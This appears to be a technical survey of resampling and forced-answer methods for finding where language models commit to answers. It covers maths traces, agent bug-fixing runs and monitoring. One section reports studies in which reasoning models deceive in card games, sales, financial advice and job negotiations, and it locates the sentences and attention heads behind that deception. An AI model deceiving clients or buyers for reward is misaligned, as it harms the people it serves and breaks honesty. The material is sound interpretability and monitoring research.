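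The trivia question whose outcome collapsed at the 34th token comes from HotpotQA, and its lead was much longer. The model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972, as a step towards the answer. The correct answer was Robin Tunney, but at that token the model wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", an actress born on the same day in 1967. From then on, nearly all continuations gave Mia Sara as the answer. If the model had written "Robin" instead, the outcome distribution would have been completely different. The outcome was already settled when the model went on to state, falsely, that Mia Sara had appeared in the film in question. Forcing an answer at the end of the text gave Mia Sara almost all the probability and so did not reveal the earlier uncertainty.

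Other forks occurred at tokens that seem to carry no information about the answer. In a GSM8k problem about electricity use, most continuations ended in $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and in $504 if it wrote "by" there. Both answers are wrong, and the correct one, 21, had been the most likely outcome at the start but disappeared partway through.

A token's probability poorly predicted where the change points were. The correlation was weak and slightly positive, and many of the clearest change points fell on quite probable tokens. A nearly certain token can hardly move the outcome distribution, so if the detector puts a change point on one, a neighbouring token is probably responsible. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) compares continuations after each candidate token to tell a real fork from a high-entropy choice between near-synonyms, such as "company"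 and "company's".

The survival figures are harder to interpret. On CoinFlip, most outcome distributions stayed flat, and Bigelow and colleagues concluded that the model was certain of its answer from the start. But if 98% of continuations from a position end the same way, at most 40% of those from a branch with a probability of 5% or more can end differently, which is too small a difference to count towards the hazard at ε = 0.6. Survival on such outputs should therefore be close to 1, but the reported figure is 0.20. The survival figures also had a correlation of about zero with the change points across outputs. Some disagreement is expected because the two analyses measure different things, but the CoinFlip result suggests a problem with the survival calculation or its inputs.

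### What later models show

GPT-3.5 predates reasoning models, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Bigelow and colleagues described its behaviour as much more chaotic than its confident final answers suggested. Some of that apparent chaos may have been sampling noise, since they found in *Forking Fast* that most of the small fluctuations disappeared as they drew more continuations.

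Forks at punctuation and other minor tokens also occur in a later model. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows three GSM8K problems on which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct goes wrong after a comma, a full stop and the word "The". In each case, the continuation omits a quantity that the problem needs, such as the host of a birthday party. Reducing the model's bias toward common tokens changed the selected token and led to the right answer. The evidence is thin because it comes from three selected problems and from single greedy continuations rather than outcome distributions.

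Commitment is sometimes easier to relate to the text. Merrill and Srivastava used resampling to locate the sentences where a model committed to deception, and people who read the traces found that these sentences matched understandable shifts in the model's decision.

### From tokens to sentences

Resampling at every token becomes impractical when a model writes thousands of tokens before its answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled at the start of each sentence instead. Their traces averaged 4,208 tokens but only 144 sentences, so resampling by sentence cuts the number of positions by a factor of about 29. A sentence is also more likely than a token to correspond to a step in the reasoning. But a jump at a sentence doesn't show which word was responsible.

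They used DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, taking one correct and one incorrect trace for each. For every sentence in a trace, they sampled 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so the model could write something else. They analysed each trace only up to the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. This is a commitment point with a threshold of 0.98, as defined in the previous section.

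This comparison can understate a sentence's effect because the model often writes the same thing again. Suppose that 90% of continuations are correct after a certain sentence. When the model rewrites the sentence, 80% of the replacements mean the same thing and also lead to correct answers 90% of the time. The other 20% mean something different and lead to correct answers 30% of the time. The success rate without the original sentence is then 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78. The sentence seems to add only 12 percentage points, although replacing it with one that means something different would lower the success rate by 60 points.

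Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the continuations whose replacement sentence differs in meaning. They convert both sentences to vectors with a separate model and require a cosine similarity below 0.8, the median in their data. The *counterfactual importance* of a sentence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

importance = Σ over answers *a* of *P*(*a*) × ln(*P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*)).

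Here *P* is the distribution of answers after a replacement with a different meaning, and *Q* is the distribution after the original sentence. In the example, the importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.03. Without the filter it would be 0.06. The measure is never negative, so it doesn't show which answer the sentence made more likely. It also becomes infinite if an answer appears after the replacements but never after the original, so an investigator working with raw counts has to add a small amount to each count.

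A sentence with high counterfactual importance may not be the commitment point. In the example, the success rate rises only from 0.78 to 0.90 at this sentence, because the model was very likely to write something equivalent anyway. Much of the commitment had come earlier, when that step became likely. The unfiltered change is therefore the better measure for locating the commitment point, while the filtered measure is for finding which steps the outcome depends on.

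Sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or go back on an earlier step had the highest counterfactual importance. Calculations and recalled facts scored lower, although they made up over half of the sentences. Forced answers gave a different ranking, with calculations producing the largest shifts. This is probably because, as in the long-multiplication example, a forced answer benefits from a calculation only once the model has done it. The pattern was similar in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, though on the same ten problems. Both models come from DeepSeek's R1 family, and maths lends itself to explicit planning, so it is unclear how far the ranking extends to decisions such as refusal.

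The choice of measure matters in one trace, where the model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The model begins with 20, and the share of correct continuations falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it starts to convert the number to decimal first, and the share rises sharply. It finishes computing 19 around sentence 41. Resampling therefore detects the shift towards the right answer more than twenty sentences before the answer appears, while forced answers don't reveal the role of sentence 13.

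The filter makes the estimate of *P* less precise. If only 8 of 100 replacements differ in meaning, the estimate rests on 8 answers, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that it becomes unreliable below about 10. This affects the most predictable sentences, which are the ones the filter was meant to help with. *Thought Branches* (2025) also points out that reasoning models often bring an idea back later, after the sentence that expressed it has been removed.

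### Which futures are open, and why

Resampling gives direct evidence of how likely each outcome is from a given prefix. It needs no access to the model's activations and works for any outcome an investigator can label. If two prefixes differ in only one token, and their outcome rates differ by more than chance would explain, the choice of token caused the difference.

This holds only if the continuations can run to their natural end. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut reasoning traces on maths problems at various points and gave each continuation 1,024 tokens. In some traces, the success rate rose suddenly once the remaining work fitted within that limit, which looked like a breakthrough. When Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from prefixes of only 16 tokens. If the length has to be limited, unfinished continuations should be counted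 as a separate outcome, so that running out of tokens isn't mistaken for commitment to failure.

Bulut also compared each prefix with a fresh start that had the same total number of tokens. Across 178 pairings of a problem with a small model, only one prefix met his criterion for offering something a fresh start could not. The other outputs may still have been committed. If nearly all continuations from the bare prompt are correct, nearly all continuations from a later prefix may be correct too, even if the text in between did not make success more likely.

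Resampling can't explain why a branch leads where it does. The parenthesis in the electricity problem changed the answer, but the counts don't show whether the model had already computed something that depended on it or just went on to write different text. Bogdan and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. Some heads concentrated on a few earlier sentences, and those sentences tended to have more influence on later ones as measured by resampling, though the average correlation was only 0.22. Sentences that check earlier work received a lot of this attention but had little effect on the final answer.

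Some evidence suggests that a model's activations reflect how undecided the outcome is. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* that the more uncertain a model was at a token, the more easily they could steer it by changing its activations.

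## How many samples are needed, and how to search with fewer

Each point on an outcome curve is an estimate from a limited number of continuations, so chance alone can produce what looks like a commitment point. More continuations reduce the error but take more computation. Drawing 50 from each of 100 prefixes, for example, means generating the rest of the output 5,000 times. An investigator can use fewer continuations by pooling the results from neighbouring prefixes, or by measuring only a few prefixes, concentrated where the outcome seems to change.

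### The error in a measured jump

Continuations from the same prefix are independent draws. If each one ends in refusal with probability *q*, the share of refusals among *M* continuations has a standard error of

√(*q*(1 − *q*) / *M*).

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. It is largest when *q* is 0.5, where it equals 0.5/√*M*. That gives 0.07 for 50 continuations and 0.16 for 10.

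A jump is the difference between two estimates, so its squared standard error is the sum of their squared standard errors. With 50 continuations at each prefix, the standard error of the jump is √(0.07² + 0.07²) = 0.10, and with 10 it is 0.22. The ten-sentence example used earlier to compare criteria has a jump of 0.32 at sentence 5. That is about three standard errors with 50 continuations per prefix, which would seldom happen by chance, but only about one and a half with 10, which would happen by chance quite often.

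| Continuations per prefix | Largest standard error of a rate | Largest standard error of a difference | A jump of 0.32, in standard errors | Upper bound on an outcome that never occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 1.4 | 0.21 |
| 24 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 2.2 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 3.2 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 4.5 | 0.03 |

Long traces make the problem worse because each additional sentence is another chance for a false jump. Suppose the true probability of refusal stays at 0.5 for 100 sentences. With 10 continuations per prefix, the estimate rises by more than 0.3 at 5.8% of the sentences, which gives about six false jumps per trace. With 50 continuations, it does so at 0.09% of the sentences, or about one false jump in every eleven traces.

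Picking the largest estimated jump also exaggerates its size, because sampling error probably inflated that estimate. To correct this, researchers can sample fresh continuations from just before and just after the chosen sentence and estimate the jump from those alone.

### Showing that an outcome is rare

The formula above fails when an outcome never occurs in the sample. If none of 8 continuations deletes a file, the estimated rate and its estimated standard error are both 0, as if 8 continuations were enough to rule out deletion.

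The *Wilson bound* avoids this by using the standard error at the true rate instead of the observed one. It is the largest true rate *u* from which the observed share is no more than *z* standard errors away. If the outcome occurred in none of *M* continuations, *u* satisfies

*u* = *z* × √(*u*(1 − *u*) / *M*), which gives *u* = *z*² / (*M* + *z*²).

For a one-sided 95% bound, *z* is 1.645 and *z*² is 2.71. The upper bound is 2.71/10.71 = 0.25 when there are no cases in 8 continuations, and 2.71/26.71 = 0.10 when there are none in 24.

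Showing that an outcome's probability is below a small limit takes many continuations. For the only rival outcome, a limit of 0.05 requires 52 continuations without a single case. The monitor described earlier, which tolerates a 1% chance of deleting a file, would need 268 without a deletion. These counts use the Wilson bound, an approximation that is a little too low when there are zero cases. An exact binomial calculation gives upper bounds of 0.31 for 8 continuations and 0.12 for 24, and requires 299 continuations for the 1% limit.

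### Pooling neighbouring prefixes

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues also measured how quickly the small fluctuations in an outcome curve shrink with more sampling. They took two questions with 1,000 continuations per candidate token, divided the continuations into separate groups and compared the groups' outcome distributions. The differences shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√*M*, where *M* is the group size, as expected for independent draws from a fixed prefix.

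Between forks the curve is smooth, so neighbouring prefixes can share their data. If three of them have nearly the same outcome distribution, 30 continuations from each are worth nearly 90 from one. The smoothing method in *Forking Fast* exploits this in three steps:

1. Search the counts for abrupt changes and divide the output into segments at those places.
2. Within each segment, pool the counts from neighbouring positions, giving nearer positions more weight.
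3. Choose how readily to declare a change, and how widely to pool, by holding back some of the continuations and checking which settings predict them best.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the method on 100 multiple-choice questions, using 200 continuations per candidate token as the reference. They resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B at every sentence. The table gives the factor by which smoothing multiplied the effective number of continuations.

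| Continuations per candidate token | Llama, every token | Llama, every fourth token | Reasoning model, every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

With 5 continuations at every token, the smoothed curve was about as accurate as an unsmoothed curve with 110 per token. Smoothing helps less as the raw estimates improve, and with 100 continuations it helps little.

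Smoothing helps least near large forks, which matter most for commitment. The size of a fork is the shift in the outcome distribution, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in the outcomes' probabilities. With two outcomes, this equals the absolute change in either one's probability. Smoothing still improved the estimates near forks of at least 0.10, but the advantage disappeared for those of at least 0.15, and for those of at least 0.20 the smoothed curve was slightly worse than the raw data. A likely reason is that a detector working from few samples sometimes misses a break or misplaces it by a token or two, so pooling mixes continuations from before and after the fork.

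Measuring at widely spaced tokens causes a similar loss. With 30 continuations per candidate token, the error near forks rose from 0.07 when measuring every fourth token to 0.09 at every eighth and 0.16 at every sixteenth. Spacing wider than sixteen tokens did not increase the error further, because measurements sixteen tokens apart already effectively missed the fork.

The method's uncertainty estimates aren't reliable either. On the questions used to develop it, its 90% intervals contained the true value only 48% to 64% of the time, and the paper recommends using the point estimates alone. An investigator can therefore use a smoothed curve to choose candidate positions, but should judge the size of a jump from raw counts on either side. The test continuations were short, at most 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for the reasoning model. An AI agent carried out the research and wrote the first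 draft under human direction.

### Searching traces that end in deception

If the curve is flat apart from a few jumps, most prefixes don't need measuring at all. Merrill and Srivastava relied on this to study 100,000 reasoning traces from four models. They placed each model in five situations where deception pays, without ever asking it to deceive:

- In the card game described earlier, the model can lie about its cards.
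- A maze guide earns money for every instruction, so a longer route pays better.
- A financial adviser earns the highest commission on the product that is worst for the client.
- A used-car seller knows about defects that the buyer is asking about.
- A job candidate can invent a better offer from another employer.

The maze label is the weakest of the automatic labels because it counts any move off the shortest route as deceptive, even if the model made a mistake.

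For each starting situation, they sampled responses until they had one honest and one deceptive trace. They estimated the probability of deception at each prefix they measured from 50 continuations. In a deceptive trace, they used binary search to look for the first prefix where that probability exceeded 0.5. They measured the middle of the trace, kept the half in which the crossing should lie, and repeated. They then measured eight more prefixes, each time choosing the one halfway between the two neighbouring measured prefixes with the largest rise in probability between them.

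This came to 14 or 15 prefixes per trace, about a fifth to a third of the sentences. The project still took 24 GPUs roughly six weeks and generated 91.5 billion tokens.

A test of whether 50 continuations were enough used 100 continuations at every sentence of 100 short traces from the card game as the reference for smaller samples. The average error was 0.103 with 10 continuations, 0.058 with 25 and 0.033 with 50. In traces where the reference had a jump of at least 0.3, the jump was located to within one sentence 74% of the time with 10 continuations, 88% with 25 and 94% with 50.

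These figures somewhat understate the error from using fewer samples. The smaller samples came from the same 100 continuations as the reference, so a sample of 50 supplies half the data for the curve it is compared to. Its error against the true rate would be about 1.4 times as large, or 0.047. The test also counts jumps that the small samples missed but not false jumps they added.

Merrill and Srivastava set their threshold at 0.3 because it is three standard errors of a difference with 50 continuations. In most models only a minority of deceptive traces contained a rise that large:

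| Model | Deceptive traces with a rise above 0.3 | Average position of the first rise | Honest traces with a fall above 0.3 | Average position of the first fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% of the way through | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

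When there was a jump, it tended to come in the second half of the reasoning, so a monitor would have some text to read before it and little after. The average position, calculated only from traces that had a jump, varies by situation. In gpt-oss-20b's honest traces about used cars, the first fall came a third of the way through on average.

Anyone repeating the measurements should note that the paper gives the sampling temperature as 0.7 in the main text and 0.5 in an appendix.

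### What a trace without a jump means

A deceptive trace can have no recorded jump because the probability started high or rose gradually, as mentioned earlier, or because the search missed the jump. The search measures only some of the prefixes, and a true jump of exactly 0.3 has only about an even chance of measuring above 0.3.

In the table, the starting probability of deception seems to explain much of the difference between models. Models with fewer rises in deceptive traces have more falls in honest ones, without exception. If a model usually deceives, its probability of deception starts high, so it has little room to rise and a lot of room to fall. The contrast is sharper within single situations. As a maze guide, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a large rise in 81.8% of its deceptive traces and a large fall in 1.6% of its honest ones. As a job candidate, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had a large rise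 in 2.0% of its deceptive traces and a large fall in 63.7% of its honest ones.

On this reading, gpt-oss-20b may already be likely to deceive before it writes anything, and its reasoning then occasionally leads it away from deception. The 16.0% therefore doesn't mean that the model drifts into deception gradually. Estimating the probability of deception at the bare prompt would show whether this explanation holds for a given trace.

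A high or low starting probability can't explain all the traces without a large jump. In the card game, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had a large rise in only 26.1% of deceptive traces and a large fall in only 10.9% of honest ones. Wherever the probability started, it could have moved far in at least one direction, so gradual change or missed jumps must be more common there.

### What a binary search can miss

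A binary search assumes that once the probability passes 0.5, it stays above 0.5. Suppose that in a trace of 16 sentences the probability of deception is 0.2 at the prompt, rises to 0.8 at sentence 3, drops back to 0.2 at sentence 6, then rises to 0.9 at sentence 12 and stays there. The search measures sentence 8 first, finds 0.2 and discards everything before it, so it returns sentence 12 and misses the earlier rise. The refinements don't help, because the probability is the same at the prompt and at sentence 8, and nothing suggests that it rose and fell in between.

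Sentence 12 is the lasting crossing, so an investigator looking for the first one would get the wrong sentence and miss that the model nearly committed to deception and then reversed. When there are several crossings, a binary search is only guaranteed to find one of them, and which one depends on where the measurements are taken.

Noise can also send the search into the wrong half. If the true probability at a measured prefix is 0.55, an estimate from 50 continuations is 0.5 or lower more than a quarter of the time. Measuring the probability at widely spaced points across the whole trace before narrowing the search protects against both problems, although it will still miss a rise and fall between two neighboring points.

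### Whether the jumps mean anything to a reader

Merrill and Srivastava had paid online workers read extracts around 100 of the detected jumps, with five workers for each. In one task, workers predicted what the model would do after reading an extract that either stopped just before the jump or included it. When the extract stopped before the jump, the majority answer was "unclear" for 73.9% of the extracts and "deceptive" for 26.1%. When it included the jump, which added one sentence, the shares were 21.3% and 78.7%. Any added sentence gives a reader more information, so comparing these results with those for sentences that were not jumps would make the evidence stronger.

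In the other task, workers marked the earliest sentence at which the decision became clear, or said that there was none. When a majority chose a sentence, it matched the detected one 96.8% of the time. But workers saw no clear decision in 34.2% of individual responses, and the majority saw none in roughly a third of the examples overall and about half of those for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. If those examples count as disagreements, the workers and the method agreed on about two-thirds of the examples. Resampling seems to detect some changes that aren't clear from the text.

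If approaching jumps could be predicted with little compute, an investigator could use the predictions to choose where to sample continuations. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four of the five situations and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers that used only the words did hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of at most 0.544. Those that used the model's attention reached 0.641 to 0.729, depending on the model. The most useful features compared attention on the current sentence with attention on earlier text, and tracked how that balance changed from one sentence to the next. Adding activations raised the range to 0.701 to 0.755. Such classifiers could help rank sentences for sampling, but they would often be wrong if used to flag jumps, since most sentences are not jumps.

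They also tested whether particular attention heads contribute to the jump. For each deceptive sentence, they sampled an honest continuation from the prefix just before it, then replaced the activations of selected heads during the deceptive sentence with those from the honest text. They chose these heads, 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's total, using only the card game. The swap cut the average probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens by 45.5% to 75.4% in the card game and by 30.7% to 77.3% in the other situations. Swapping the activations of randomly chosen heads usually cut it by less than 15%.

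This shows that the heads help produce that sentence, but the model could still deceive using different words. In a more direct test, steering the same heads in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B while it wrote the next 50 tokens lowered the rate of deception only from 63.0% to 51.9%.

### Finding where an agent's run was lost

An *agent* works on a task by running commands and reading the results, so a continuation has to start from the right files as well as the right text. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) resampled agents that were trying to fix real software bugs and used automated tests to check each fix. Their *prefix value* is the probability that the agent succeeds if it resumes after a given step with what remains of its 100-step limit.

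To restore the files, they re-ran the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and dropped the runs whose results differed from the original, about a quarter of the total. Most tasks were also unsuitable because the agent, which used Qwen3.6-27B, nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Only 21 of 150 tasks had between two and six successes in eight attempts. The main study used 47 failed runs from those tasks.

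Their schedule measures the whole run coarsely before it narrows the search:

1. *Screening.* Draw 8 continuations at every fifth step up to step 50 and every tenth step after that.
2. *Bisection.* Take up to three gaps where the success rate falls by at least 0.25, and measure midpoints until the fall lies between two consecutive steps.
3. *Confirmation.* Raise both ends of the largest fall to 32 continuations.
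4. *Certification.* At the first screened step with no successes, draw up to 24 continuations. If the Wilson bound is below 0.15, search backwards for the earliest step that also passes. If it isn't, try the next step with no successes.

A run took 276 continuations on average, plus 55 to test the judges described below. Measuring every step of a typical 75-step run at 32 continuations per step would take 2,400.

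The largest fall in a run often shrank when more continuations were sampled to confirm it. After confirmation, the largest fall had 32 continuations on both sides in only 13 of the 47 runs. In the other 34, the fall chosen for confirmation had shrunk, and another fall with fewer samples had become the largest.

Many of the failures had no single decisive step. In 17 runs, one fall accounted for at least half of the lost success probability, while in the other 30 the loss was spread over several steps. When Shen and colleagues simulated their schedule repeatedly on the measured curves, it found the step with the largest fall 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. On artificial curves with one fall of at least 0.4, it came within one step 94% of the time. The method therefore works when there is a large fall, and its lower accuracy on the measured curves is mostly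 because real losses were often spread over several steps and the samples were small.

They put more trust in the *certified point of no return*, the earliest step from which the upper bound on success stays at or below 0.15. This is a criterion of bounded rivals, with success as the rival outcome. If the true success rate were 0.15, all 24 continuations would fail only 2% of the time, but testing several candidate steps raises the chance of a false certificate. A single success in 24 prevents certification, because the Wilson formula then gives an upper bound of 0.17 (the paper prints 0.19).

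All 47 runs received a certified point, but nearly any failed run would, because it always ends with no chance of success. The certificate is also weaker than its definition, because the schedule draws 24 continuations at the candidate step but only 8 at many later steps. In one run, the certified point is step 76, but the fitted curve falls most, by about 0.21, at step 98, so the success rate can't have stayed below 0.15 in between. An investigator who needs the guarantee to hold for later steps has to sample them as heavily as the candidate step.

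Real recoveries seem to be uncommon in these runs. The estimated success rate rose by at least 0.25 between neighbouring measured steps in 33 of the 47 curves, but in only two was the rise too large for noise to be a likely explanation. In one, the agent succeeded in 2 of 8 continuations from step 60 and in all 8 from step 70. Sampling only 8 continuations per step would miss many smaller recoveries.

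### Comparing the measured point with a reader's judgement

Reading a transcript to find where a run went wrong takes much less compute than repeated sampling. Shen and colleagues gave the transcripts to four OpenAI models and asked each to mark the first mistake. Of 162 marks, 67 came before the largest fall in the success rate, 7 coincided with it, 45 came between it and the certified point of no return, and 43 came after that point.

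This disagreement is partly due to uncertainty about where the largest fall in success rate occurs. A more direct test drew at least 16 continuations just before and just after each marked step. At 64 of 95 distinct steps, the measured success rate didn't fall. That count slightly overstates how often there was no fall, because with 16 continuations a true fall of 0.1 from a rate of 0.5 would go undetected about a third of the time. But only 4 of the 95 steps had a measured fall of 0.2 or more, so the marked steps rarely reduced the agent's chance of success by much.

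A human annotator did not do clearly better. Of the 23 steps the annotator marked, 2 coincided with the largest fall in success rate and 10 came after the point of no return. Ten of the 23 had enough continuations to check whether the success rate fell there, and at 5 of those it didn't.

In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, the judges marked later steps than the one where the agent's success rate fell. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from step 5 and in none of 32 from step 6, where it ran a harmless file search because it had begun to suspect the wrong part of the code. Three of the four judges marked step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth marked step 49.

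These results look inconsistent with the deception study, in which readers who chose a sentence nearly always chose the detected one, but the tasks were quite different. Those readers looked for a decision in short extracts, each selected because it contained a jump above 0.3, whereas the judges looked for an error in whole runs, most of which had no dominant fall. A wrong step can have no effect on the outcome if the agent usually recovers from it, and a step that looks reasonable can make the task fail. Readers may therefore be able to confirm a commitment point found by resampling but unable to find one on their own.

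Shen and colleagues also used the measured success rates to decide when to start again. For 30 of the runs, they picked the earliest step at which a fresh attempt, limited to the remaining steps, looked at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. They made eight fresh attempts for each run, and these succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

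When an agent has a fixed number of steps, the limit itself causes some of the measured loss. The agent ran out of steps in 31% of all continuations. When Shen and colleagues repeated the screening of ten runs and gave every continuation the full 100 steps, the largest fall in the curve moved later in four runs, and in two of those it moved to the end of the run. In those two runs, the agent had not yet made the task unsolvable at the step where the original curve fell, but it had too few steps left to solve it.

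## Asking for the answer early

Most of the computation in resampling goes to generating text of which the investigator needs only the last line. If the outcome is a short answer, such as a number or an option letter, asking for it at the prefix takes less computation. The investigator can cut the reasoning short and force an answer, or list the possible answers in advance and compute the probability the model assigns to each. Either method processes at most a few dozen extra tokens per prefix, while a single continuation can run to thousands. However, both measure the answer the model would give if it stopped at the prefix, which may differ from the answer it would reach if it continued.

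### Cutting the reasoning short

Scalena and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Let the model write its whole reasoning trace and its answer.
2. Split the trace into sentences.
3. Cut the trace after each sentence, and once before the first. At each cut, add the marker that ends the model's reasoning, then the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and an opening bracket.
4. Decode the answer greedily and record the probability of its first token.
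5. Check with a program whether the answer matches the one given after the full trace, counting 3/2 and 1.5 as the same.

A trace of 144 sentences requires 145 of these short answers. For multiple-choice questions, the investigator can skip decoding and compare the probabilities of the option letters, as Boppana and colleagues did.

*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) uses two forms of this ending, both on models accessed over the internet. One closes the reasoning block and starts the response with "Answer:", much as above. The other sends a new request with reasoning switched off, quotes the partial reasoning back to the model, and asks for an answer and a confidence level. In the second form the model reads its reasoning as part of a message, so the two forms may give different answers, and investigators should report which one they used.

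Forced answers can also change briefly and then change back. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence in three Qwen3 models' traces and looked for the last switch. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, these brief changes occurred about three times per trace. Suppose the answers at ten successive cuts are C, C, B, C, D, D, C, D, D, D. The last switch puts the commitment point at the eighth cut because of the single C at the seventh. Datta and colleagues smooth the sequence with the kind of waiting rule suggested earlier for monitors, accepting a new answer only when it has held for a set number of cuts. With a two-cut rule, the smoothed answer becomes D at the sixth cut and stays there.

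Averaged over the datasets, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote 760 more tokens of reasoning after the last change. In about half of the multiple-choice questions, it gave the same answer at every cut, including the one before any reasoning. When the task was to select a tool, the answer almost never changed.

### How far to trust a forced answer

In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut off a model's traces partway and compared the answer it gave when forced to answer there with the answers it reached in eight free continuations. When they cut Qwen3-32B's traces on competition mathematics after the first 10%, at least six of the eight continuations reached the correct answer for 70% of the problems, but the forced answer was correct for only 34%. Asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, the model gave 50 when forced and the correct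 −50 in all eight continuations. By 70% of the way through the traces, the two methods differed by less than 5 percentage points.

In Wang and Zhu's control on the same mathematics problems, eight attempts from scratch did nearly as well as eight continuations from the 10% prefix, with a difference of 1.4 points. This suggests that, as in the long-multiplication example, the model had probably not solved these problems yet but would reliably do so if it had room to work. That explanation is simpler than Wang and Zhu's conclusion that the model has the answer before it can state it.

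But some of the failures come from the forced ending itself. In 59% of the 208 cases where the continuations succeeded and the forced answer failed, the model produced a random string of one or two characters, which looks more like disruption than an unfinished calculation. The gaps also varied with the wording of the ending, from 39 to 45 points for endings that asked for a boxed answer, the usual format for mathematics, to 56 to 94 points for other endings. A poor forced answer early in a trace is therefore weak evidence that the outcome is still open.

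An investigator can learn the distribution of forced answers without sampling them repeatedly. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied models that forecast events and found that probabilities read directly from the model matched the distribution of sampled forced answers almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.982. In the same study, an answer forced before any reasoning matched the model's most common answer with reasoning on 67% of questions, which gives another measure of how often reasoning matters.

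### Scoring fixed answers at every token

If the possible answers are known in advance, the investigator can follow their probabilities token by token without stopping the model's output. Zhang and colleagues did this for yes-or-no questions. At each position they take the text so far, append a wording of the answer such as "Verdict: yes", and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

*S*(*y*) = Σ over tokens of log *p*(token | text so far, earlier tokens of *y*).

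If an answer has several accepted wordings, they add the wordings' probabilities together before taking the logarithm. The score for the question is the log-odds

δ = *S*(yes) − *S*(no),

and the probability of "yes", if the model had to choose between the two answers, is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−δ)).

Suppose that halfway through the working, the model gives "Verdict: yes" a probability of 0.0074 and "Verdict: no" a probability of 0.0010. Both are small because the model is about to write something else. Their ratio is 7.4, so δ = ln 7.4 = 2.0, and the probability of "yes" when only these two verdicts are considered is 1 / (1 + 0.135) = 0.88. The score leaves out everything else the model might write, including any text that would change the verdict.

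The commitment time is a version of the lasting crossing. It is the earliest token where δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and after which δ doesn't change sign before the onset. The lead is the number of tokens from there to the onset. If δ is 3.1, −0.4, 1.2, 2.3, 0.8 and 4.0 over the first six tokens and the model writes "yes" as the seventh, the commitment time is token 4 and the lead is 3. Token 1 doesn't count because the sign changes at token 2. Token 4 still counts despite the drop to 0.8 because δ can fall below 2 afterwards as long as it keeps its sign.

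### What the leads in Qwen3-4B measure

Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct small arithmetic questions and had it fill in a five-line template with the verdict on the last line. They decoded greedily and collected 96 responses for each version of the parity question and 64 for the comparison.

| Question | Mean onset (token) | Mean lead | Mean lead in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* even? | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
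| The same, with a reworded prompt | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| The same, answered "affirmative" or "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is *a* + *b* greater than *c* + *d*? | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The replication used stricter templates, and scoring began only after a check that the program could read the answers. The lead stayed positive but shrank by more than half in every row, and by a factor of about four or five for parity. Unreadable answers can't explain the difference, because the program also read every output in the main runs. The templates are a more likely cause, so the lead of 17 to 31 tokens depends on those templates as much as on the model. The leads on the parity questions in the main runs were also skewed, with a median of only 9 or 10 tokens, below the average.

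The template reveals the answer before the program can detect it, because the fourth line, "parity = even" or "parity = odd", shows what the verdict on the fifth will be. Only a handful of tokens separate "even" from "yes", about as many as the replication's lead on the parity questions. If the replication kept that line, its score may have settled only after the text had already revealed the answer.

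The comparison question gives better evidence of early commitment. In the main run, the score settled around the fifth or sixth token on average, before the model could have written out both sums. This is probably because the numbers in the prompt often make it easy to guess which sum is larger.

### Commitment to a wrong answer

The score can settle on a wrong answer. The model got 10 of the 64 comparisons wrong in the main run, and in 8 of those the score had settled on the wrong answer before the onset, with a mean lead of 18.6 tokens. These commitments were weaker than the correct ones. Just before the verdict, δ was 6.2 away from zero, compared with 13.8 when the answer was correct, and its sign had changed more often. Eight cases are too few to say whether a monitor could use that difference.

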